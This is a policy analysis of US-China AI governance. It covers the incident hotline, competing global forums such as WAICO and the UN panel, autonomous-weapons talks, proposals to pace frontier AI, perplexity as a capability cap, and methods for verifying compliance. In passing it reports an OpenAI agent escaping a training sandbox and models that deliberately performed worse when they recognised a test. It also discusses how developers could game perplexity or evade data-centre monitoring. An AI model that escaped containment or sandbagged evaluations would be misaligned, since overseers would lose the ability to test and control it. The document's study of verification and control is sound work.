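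Sun disagrees with Chen that trust must come first. He thinks the channel requires only that both countries admit they are vulnerable. Sun has the better argument about warnings. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when they trusted each other very little. But a line between distrustful governments can still fail if nobody answers. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government may stay silent deliberately to show anger, and no technical arrangement can prevent that. Regular test messages and a promise to answer within an hour would at least make a failure to answer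 more obvious.

The dialogue on AI has become more closely linked to trade since the 2024 Geneva meeting on AI risk, which the Chinese side used to object to American technology restrictions. AI is now part of the trade negotiations themselves. Scholars at Fudan University see a practical advantage in this, because the trade teams meet often and their channel has proved fairly stable. The New York meeting was the trade teams' eighth round of consultations, while the earlier AI talks had only one round. The scholars also expect the dialogue to lean towards trade-related subjects such as export controls.

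MacCarthy and Schonander recommend a modest exchange of technical practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, AI help with building weapons, and unreliable systems, with no bargaining over export controls, open models or access to American models. Their advice is sensible but hard to follow when the same two officials also have to settle tariffs at the same meetings. A Chinese negotiator can reasonably ask why China should help make American models safer when it cannot buy the chips they run on.

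The greater danger is that a quarrel over something else will stop the talks. Beijing suspended climate talks with Washington in August 2022, after the speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and broke off talks on nuclear arms control in July 2024 over American arms sales to the island. If the tariff truce collapses in Miami, the AI dialogue could stop too. The incident channel would be easier to protect than the talks, since it needs only a small staff and no agreement on anything else. The two governments could publicly commit to keeping it open whatever happens to trade, but so far they have not.

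## Competing plans for global AI rules

The United States and China both take part in international talks on AI, but neither has let an international body regulate its developers. The US government opposes global rules and wants other countries to buy American technology. China supports a leading role for the United Nations (UN) and is setting up its own AI organisation, mainly for developing countries.

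| Forum | Can it bind its members? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | No | Member | Outside |
| Pax Silica, a supply-chain group | No | Founder | Outside |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | Took part at working level | Backs UN leadership |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | Voted against appointing it | Voted for it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Unclear | Outside | Founder and host |
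| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Wants a nonbinding text | Has proposed a narrow ban |

### American alliances and exports

At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected any global scheme to control AI. His science adviser, Kratsios, had taken much the same position at the Security Council a year earlier. Trump argues that regulation could let China overtake the United States, and he has often said that whichever country leads in AI "wins", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

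President Trump has been more open to international uses of AI than to international rules for it. In 2025 he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would develop an AI system to check compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons.

The US administration is more comfortable in smaller groups of allies. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June 2026. France invited executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies to lunch with the leaders. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls the invitation unprecedented. Three days before the summit opened, the US Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models.

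The G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. They promised AI systems suited to the user's age, coordinated action against AI-generated images of child abuse, and rules that work across their countries. They also discussed supply chains, AI infrastructure and how to share information about incidents. But their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme for developers to report how they manage risk, although ministers had updated it in May. G7 declarations are political promises, with no penalty for governments that break them.

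Washington has put more effort into selling AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme to export complete packages of American technology. A group of companies might offer a foreign government chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications together, with US loans and diplomatic support. A country that runs its hospitals and ministries on such a package would find it expensive to switch to Chinese suppliers later, so exports can spread American technical standards without a treaty.

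Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, does similar work for supply chains in chips, AI and rare earths. Ten new partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at its second summit in late June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth. As part of the initiative, the State Department is offering three grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

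American export controls have made this sales pitch harder to make. Cameron Kerry, who co-wrote the summit guide, argued in a separate Brookings article that the ban on Anthropic's models had badly damaged the administration's hopes of exporting American AI.

### What the UN can decide

In 2024 the two governments supported each other's AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly. The American resolution promoted safe and trustworthy AI, and the Chinese one promoted wider access for developing countries. In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms for two new bodies, a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

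The United States no longer supported the panel when the Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China in favour, the Associated Press reported. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel has two American and two Chinese members.

The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, warn that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents could handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

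At a doubling time of four months, the tasks grow eightfold between annual reports. The panel plans shorter papers in between, on the environment, child safety and which methods of governance work. It made no policy recommendations because the co-chairs thought they would politicise its evidence. Even so, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

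The Global Dialogue met for the first time on 6 and 7 July, also in Geneva. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

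The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. China says it wants the UN to be the "main channel" for global AI governance, China Daily reports. At a neighbouring UN summit that week, a research institute under China's industry ministry invited organisations worldwide to pool their tools for testing AI models. Joint testing would do more for safety than most of that summer's declarations if it covered dangerous abilities and leading developers took part.

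Neither UN body can make rules. The panel supplies evidence and the Dialogue hosts discussions. The General Assembly, which created both, can make recommendations on AI but cannot pass laws. The Security Council can impose obligations on every country, but the United States and China each have a veto there. Magliveras (2026), an international lawyer at the University of the Aegean, adds that the UN is not discussing a general treaty on AI.

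### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Asia Times counts 28 partners besides China, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia, but no member of the G7. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, Qianlong (2026) reported. By November, China's Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, according to 第一财经.

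The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature was the first to ratify it, on 6 November. On 18 November the Russian government accepted it and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news site Vesti (2026). No third ratification was known as of early December, so WAICO probably does not yet exist in law.

Under the agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat does the daily work. The Council can meet when two-thirds of the members are present. It seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by a two-thirds majority of those voting. If all 38 countries joined, 26 could hold a meeting and 18 of them could carry a decision. With only three members, two could meet, and one could decide alone if the other abstained. Magliveras thinks starting with so few members would defeat the purpose of an international organisation.

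Members will pay annual fees based on their class in the UN's postal agency. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the Council approves and the money does not distort its aims. Chinese AI companies could therefore help fund an organisation that influences which technology its members buy.

The agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. Its work includes matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source development. Members also have the general aim of dealing with AI risks together. Magliveras thinks WAICO could in time produce binding principles. However, Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have promised joining will not bring "unnecessary constraints" on a country's AI development. If WAICO keeps that promise, it cannot do much to restrain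 a dangerous model.

### Training and open models for poorer countries

Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time on 17 July, the day after the signing. Official delegations from 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). China's planning agency published examples of AI projects from more than 20 countries and an action plan for cooperation in eight areas, including computing, open models and security.

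Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If only WAICO's 37 other founding members shared these places equally, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry with no AI staff, but it would not be enough to create a domestic AI industry. Xi also announced regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings.

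China's larger offer is open models, which Xi called a "historic opportunity". A government with little money can download one and adapt it to its needs, although attackers can download it too. Bessent said in September that the United States needed more open-source models of its own to counter China.

China may struggle to sustain this offer. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from the Slovak think tank CEIAS, Natixis economist Alicia García Herrero points out that nobody can charge much for a model when its weights are free. Fierce competition already keeps Chinese developers' profits low. If investors lose patience, Beijing may have to subsidise the developers or accept that some will stop releasing their weights.

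In the same collection, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the think tank, says WAICO mostly groups together projects that China already runs with individual countries. She thinks that if it spreads Chinese models, it could also improve safety by insisting on better testing of their weak safeguards. Nothing announced so far commits it to doing so.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Experts have two years to write a text, but the conference did not settle whether the text would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by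 the end of 2026.

The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The talks take place under a 1980 convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so either country could block a treaty. The US military's own policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In June Trump ordered the Defense Department to update the policy within 90 days.

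China has called for a ban since 2018, but only on using fully autonomous weapons, not on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it said that governments should prohibit "unacceptable" weapons and regulate the rest. An unacceptable weapon, in China's definition, has all of these features:

- it is lethal
- no human can intervene at any point in its mission
- nobody can stop it once it has started
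- it kills indiscriminately
- it can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect.

Few armies would want such a weapon. A drone that chose its own targets but had a working recall signal would fall outside the ban, regardless of its accuracy. China could therefore support a binding treaty on these terms and give up very little. In December 2023, it abstained on the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which the United States supported under Biden.

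The November decision needed consensus, so China at least did not block it. Elsewhere, China's record is similar to that of the United States. Reuters reported that both governments declined to sign a nonbinding declaration on military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026, while 35 of the 85 countries present signed it.

### Whether China is seeking influence

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China wants to write global AI rules to help its companies and spread the Communist Party's political preferences. They mention a safety benchmark from the same Chinese institute that proposed joint testing in Geneva. One of the benchmark's categories covers "sensitive politics", including territorial claims and history. If a country copied China's filing system, Chinese chatbots would already be prepared for its tests,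 while an American company would have to adapt its product or stay out of that market.

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, thinks the influence would come gradually. An organisation that trains officials, sets technical standards and builds networks can make state control of information seem normal, even if it never passes a rule. He is especially worried that Serbia, a European country, joined at the start.

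Beijing answers that it is offering a public good and giving poorer countries a say. Its officials say that WAICO respects its members' equality, supports the UN and leaves members free to work with others. Guterres, who attended the signing, gave this argument some support by saying that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Chinese commentators also direct the accusation at Washington. One columnist quoted by Asia Times wrote that Washington was using its talks with Beijing to push global rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

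China is seeking influence, as the United States does through its exports and Pax Silica. The training and models China provides can still be useful to the countries that receive them. The accusation that China is seeking influence would become more serious if WAICO steered its members towards Chinese suppliers or wrote political censorship into shared standards, but it has not yet started work. Not all of its members have sided with China. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, which suggests that some governments want technology from both powers.

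### Whether the United States has left the field empty

Wong and Fedasiuk distrust China's efforts, and for the same reason they want Washington to take part in the UN's work. They concede that Chinese diplomacy may be more show than substance, but think it still wins friends when nobody offers an alternative. Blablová adds that sudden changes in American policy, such as the short-lived controls on Anthropic's models, can make China look like the steadier partner.

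The administration responds that countries gain more from adopting AI than from new bodies to control it, and that the United States leads where it matters. This argument has some merit. Pax Silica has more advanced economies than WAICO and a clearer task, and 34 other countries signed its June statement. Staying away from the UN has also harmed Washington little so far, because the Dialogue and the panel cannot impose anything on American companies.

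But neither Pax Silica nor the export programme deals with AI agents that escape their developers' control or help criminals attack hospitals. The United States has the most experience of these problems and the best-equipped testers, so its limited role leaves the UN with less of the evidence it needs. Washington could share test results with the scientific panel without accepting any global rule.

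The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Assembly's members will then have to decide whether to continue it, and China will have much more say over its future if the United States again sends only an adviser.

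## Whether the two countries could agree on limits and check them

Neither the incident channel nor the UN talks limit how capable a model either country can build. In autumn 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed slowing or limiting the development of the most capable models. American officials mostly replied that the United States could not slow down unless China did. An agreement would need a limit that both governments could accept and a way for each to check that the other was complying.

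### The race argument

Officials who oppose a slowdown argue that domestic rules would hold back only American developers. They say Chinese developers would take the lead and still build the same dangerous systems, which the United States would be less able to defend against. "We can't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). A week later, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance has sounded less certain. When asked about pausing dangerous development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause as well.

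Trump makes the same argument, but his position on guardrails moved a little during the autumn. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 21 September he wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat to an American victory, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026). Three days later, as he received Xi at the White House, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. By 19 November he was again rejecting "robust regulation".

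The early November remark matters most for a negotiation. If Trump objects to guardrails only because China might gain from them, a limit on both countries would meet his objection.

In June RANE, the risk-analysis company that owns Stratfor, forecast that American limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese rivals win in both development and foreign sales. Events since then give the forecast only partial support. Kimi K3 came out within weeks of the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, far too soon for them to explain its quality. The best Chinese open-weight model was closer behind in November than in July, but two measurements are not enough to establish why. Damage to foreign sales is more plausible, since some European lawmakers treated the Fable 5 ban as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

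OpenAI has since provided another small test of the effects of a pause. It stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox. The company says this came "at a real competitive cost", but it still released GPT-6.2 in November. A short stop evidently doesn't have to mean losing the race, though a year-long one might, because the American lead on general measures is only about three months.

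The race argument is therefore strong against a long halt by one country alone. It is much weaker against requirements to test models or report incidents, which take staff and some time but don't stop a company from training. But its supporters can fairly complain about uneven treatment. According to the Center for American Progress, the US government exempted Chinese open-weight models from its unpublished review framework, so American developers face a check that their Chinese competitors do not.

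### Whether American limits would slow China too

The opposing argument is that Chinese developers depend on American progress because they rely on distillation. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* compares the United States to a speedboat and China to the water skier behind it, who must slow down when the boat does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment attributes China's reliance on distillation to limited computing power, which he puts at about a tenth of America's.

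How much this matters depends on how far Chinese progress would slow. Suppose American developers have a three-month lead and decide to halve their pace. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they catch up in six months. If losing stronger American models to copy slows them by a quarter, they catch up in a year. The American lead lasts only if their pace also halves.

An American slowdown would probably slow China somewhat, after a delay, but it would not guarantee that the United States stayed ahead. Distillation is only one source of Chinese progress, and Chinese developers would keep every answer they had already collected from American models.

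The effect of an American slowdown also depends on whether companies slow their research or only their releases. Chinese developers can distil only models they can access, so delaying a model's release keeps them from distilling it while American research continues. This weakens part of RANE's forecast, but the delay also reduces American companies' sales and keeps the model from people who defend networks.

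The two arguments can support the same policy. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to improve their models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm could keep up. According to ABC News, he also wanted to keep the chip controls, but wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". Chip controls would make an American slowdown safer by limiting how fast China could catch up, but they also make China less willing to join one.

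### Proposals for joint limits

Before Amodei's essay, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify how to pace development. The signatories feared that AI would speed up its own development until people could no longer understand or control the results.

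The Center for American Progress used this to propose an agenda for the September talks between the two governments. It argued that they needed a common interest rather than mutual trust. It reasoned that Chinese leaders probably think a rogue AI is more likely to come from an American company in a hurry than from a Chinese one, so they should want to know how Washington plans to prevent it. It suggested opening with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and then asking whether China would discuss pacing.

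| What the centre proposed | Position in early December |
|---|---|
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | Agreed in September, with no published rules |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None published |
| A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | Another exchange on AI promised for November but not confirmed |
| A joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | None |
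| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | None; each government published its own text |

The research proposal depends least on China's answer. Better methods of control reduce the danger from every developer that adopts them, so the centre thinks the United States might gain from publishing some even if China published nothing. Chinese developers could build them into open models that people around the world use.

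Others disagree about whether the governments should bargain over limits at all. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who supports chip controls, wants agreements that would limit China's AI development and place "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander reject this arms-control approach and prefer what Sheehan calls parallel action, in which each country adopts the safeguards it considers useful, whatever the other does. Their model is the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University also thinks a formal agreement may be nearly impossible. She would settle for the two presidents acknowledging that AI endangers both countries, which would make it easier for their officials to work on the problem.

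One practical advantage of parallel action is that neither side has to verify a step the other would take anyway. It works well for testing and incident response, but it cannot work for a limit that either government would drop if it thought the other was cheating, such as a cap on capabilities.

The companies' own proposals go further. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, propose that all frontier developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can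 get* that the plan does not specify where that limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

Amodei has concentrated on legislation. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out principles for an AI law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five: risk assessments; testing and auditing; outside evaluators with the same access as employees; a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement; and pacing of the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better versions of itself with little or no human help.

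Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A cap could benefit the leader by holding back the companies trying to overtake it. This is a reason for governments to decide where the limit lies, but it doesn't make a limit a bad idea. A voluntary deal among American companies would also leave DeepSeek and Moonshot free to continue, so the race argument would still apply.

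### Perplexity as a yardstick

Any cap needs a measure that different developers can share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity and published the company's scores (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast collection of text.

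To calculate it, a tester shows the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it gave to each word that came next. For n words with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words. A better model might give each word a probability of 1/2, making the product 1/8 and the perplexity 2.

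Lower perplexity means a stronger model, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. If the minimum were 3, the first model would be allowed, but the second would not be until its developer had shown adequate safeguards. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, instead. In bits, the loss is 2 per word for the first model and 1 for the second, so the second could compress the text into half the space.

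Perplexity reflects the gains developers make as they keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, while a limit on the computing power used in training would miss those gains. Perplexity is also a single number that tends to track how strong a model is after pretraining.

Comparing scores between developers is harder. Models process text as tokens, which can be words or parts of words, and each developer divides text differently. If two models give the same sentence a total probability of 1/64, but one splits it into three tokens and the other into six, their perplexities are 4 and 2, even though they predicted the sentence equally well. Testers can correct for this by measuring per character, but they also have to agree on the test text and keep it out of the training data.

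The more serious problem is that models gain much of their ability after pretraining, including through reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores on OpenAI's chart, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If that is right, a limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. The comparison may not be exact, because the two models divide text differently and OpenAI tested them on a small amount of data.

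Ivanov estimated the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. At the same perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's general index of capability, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. A perplexity cap would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, with a plausible range of 35% to 75% of the original speed. The cap may slow progress less than this estimate suggests, since developers who reached it would put more effort into training it didn't cover.

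Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures. But he objected that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In Ivanov's extreme example of gaming, a model that never produced the letter Z could otherwise be as capable as its developer liked, yet have infinite perplexity because it would give every word containing that letter a probability of zero.

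Using perplexity would also affect the two countries differently. If a developer publishes the weights of a model from before the later stages of training, anyone can measure its perplexity without permission, as Ivanov did. American officials could check many Chinese models this way, whereas Chinese officials would have to trust the scores OpenAI reports or inspect its models. But a Chinese developer could use distillation to improve a model after pretraining, and the score would hardly reflect the improvement.

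A limit on effort could avoid some of these problems. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would restrict how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable, and exempt narrowly defined safety and product work. They would rather count some harmless work toward the limit by mistake than let a company avoid it by relabeling its research. The limit would cover reinforcement learning, but inspectors would have to know what the chips were being used for.

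### How each country could check the other

| Method | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Declared stocks that do not match production and sales | Smuggled chips, and domestic production that a country hides |
| Monitoring data centres from outside | Large undeclared sites and unusual activity at known ones | Small or disguised sites, and the purpose of the work |
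| Inspecting training runs | Forbidden training at a declared site | Anything at an undeclared site |
| Exchanging test results | Dangerous abilities, however a model acquired them | Secret models, and models that hide what they can do |

To count chips, each country would declare how many it had and where they were. Inspectors would visit some of the sites, read serial numbers and compare the totals with the makers' records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because secret data centres would be difficult to find. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips for the whole world, so records of those chips start in only a few places. Huawei's chips would be harder to count because Beijing could understate production.

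Owners of smuggled chips would also be reluctant to declare them, since that would expose how they got them. An amnesty for declared chips would make the count much more accurate, but it would reward people who had evaded American law.

Monitors could check a data centre from outside using satellite images, electricity records and heat measurements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses 10,000 Nvidia H100s, or their equivalent, as the threshold at which a country could detect a secret facility. Those chips alone would draw up to 7 megawatts, at a maximum of 700 watts each. According to the paper, the threshold rests on a single analysis, and researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about a fifth as many chips of similar speed. A hidden site below the threshold could therefore train a very capable model, though probably not one at today's frontier.

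It is also hard to tell from outside measurements what the chips are doing. A large training run looks different from answering customers' questions because it involves constant traffic between chips. Reinforcement learning is harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of that stage generating answers, as it does for customers. Outside monitoring and perplexity therefore share a weakness, and a developer could exploit both at once. Limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips would make large training runs difficult and still let a site serve users, but someone would have to inspect the cables.

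Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines measurements of power, heat and network traffic with devices on the chips. An international council could use those devices to disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. If no method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. These terms are strict, and a shutdown could disrupt any hospitals and banks that rely on the same data centre.

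Neither government would readily trust a monitoring device that the other had built. China has already accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in its chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a solution that records the data entering and leaving a cluster, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could compare this record with what the operator said it had done, but the record alone would not show that the work was legal, and inspectors would still have to find every cluster first.

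Testing finished models measures the danger most directly, because a test of hacking skill reflects every stage of training. But it depends on honest cooperation. A government could withhold its strongest model, and some models have recognized that they were being tested and deliberately done worse. Testers would need to see a model's records and run it under several conditions, which requires far more access than exchanging scores.

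Most of these methods are not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms best suited to a treaty mostly need more research or remain speculative, while those that governments could use today would help a treaty much less. It adds that limits tied to training compute would need constant adjustment, and that regulators would eventually have to supplement them with tests of what models can do.

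Research may be the hardest thing to limit. A small team could discover a better training method with far fewer chips than it takes to train a frontier model, then send it abroad in a short file. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on research and acknowledges that studying these methods could also help people evade the limits. More capable AI could help them too, by finding weaknesses in the monitoring.

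Even good detection would not settle how the United States and China would each confirm that the other enforced the rules properly at home, or how a country should respond to a violation it caught. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover either of these political questions. If the only response is to withdraw, a government might overlook small violations to preserve the agreement.

### How security measures hinder and help

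The NSA's classified benchmark of AI models' hacking skill could help the two countries agree on which models are dangerous, but sharing the questions would spoil the test and might reveal which attacks the NSA fears most. If the United States shared only the scores, China would have to trust them.

Sharing detailed results can also be dangerous. Anyone who reads that a model can break into a certain power station controller learns that the controller is vulnerable. A report on safeguards may contain the prompts that defeat them. Testing methods are much safer to share. Experts could compare how they build a sandbox, how long they let an agent work, and how they recognise a model that is hiding its abilities. Each government could then test its own models for agreed kinds of danger and tell the other which safeguards it had required, without revealing the flaws it had found.

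Chip controls create a different problem because they affect how Beijing interprets any proposal for limits. After Amodei called in one essay for both a slowdown and continued chip controls, China's Foreign Ministry complained of "fearmongering" and the state-run Global Times called his plan a "Cold War playbook". Chinese experts told Qi that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop shared the goal of containing China. This view is too simple, since Amodei was also asking his own company and its American competitors to slow down. But it will persist as long as the same people propose both a slowdown and chip controls.

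Xiao suggests avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks. Washington did the opposite twice in 2026, publishing its distillation advisory 12 days before the New York meeting and filing its chip-rental rule three days before Shenzhen. Leaving the controls unchanged during talks would follow her advice without giving up the American lead in chips. She also points to suspicion of AI products. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then barred its staff from using the model. Researchers from the two countries have fewer chances to meet, and some fear that joining technical talks could make later travel or academic exchanges harder.

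Secrecy about domestic rules gives China another reason to hold back. Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster set two conditions in a post, according to the Center for American Progress: that Washington separate real security threats from ordinary competition, and that it show its rules also bind American companies, including through outside audits. The centre thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require audits from January 2028. That assessment is generous, since the audits are more than a year away and the federal review framework is still unpublished. The United States could easily answer the complaint by publishing the framework's rules while keeping the benchmark secret.

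Some measures that each country adopted for its own security would make an agreement easier to check. American chip licences record what exporters sell and to whom, and the November rule requires data centres abroad to find out who owns their large customers. New York's register names the biggest developers, and both New York and California collect summaries of the risks posed by models that developers use internally. Officials in China's filing system can demand technical explanations from companies. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already employ people who know how to test models for dangerous abilities.

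Nuclear agreements have also relied on countries' own records. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons keep accounts of their nuclear material, and international inspectors check those accounts. Inspectors can do little without them. The equivalent records for AI are still badly incomplete. China's chatbot filings leave out models that companies use only internally, and the state registers in the United States don't list chips. Each government could close its own gap by requiring large data centres and developers to report their chips and internal models confidentially. Neither would have to share any of this information with the other until the two had agreed on what to limit.
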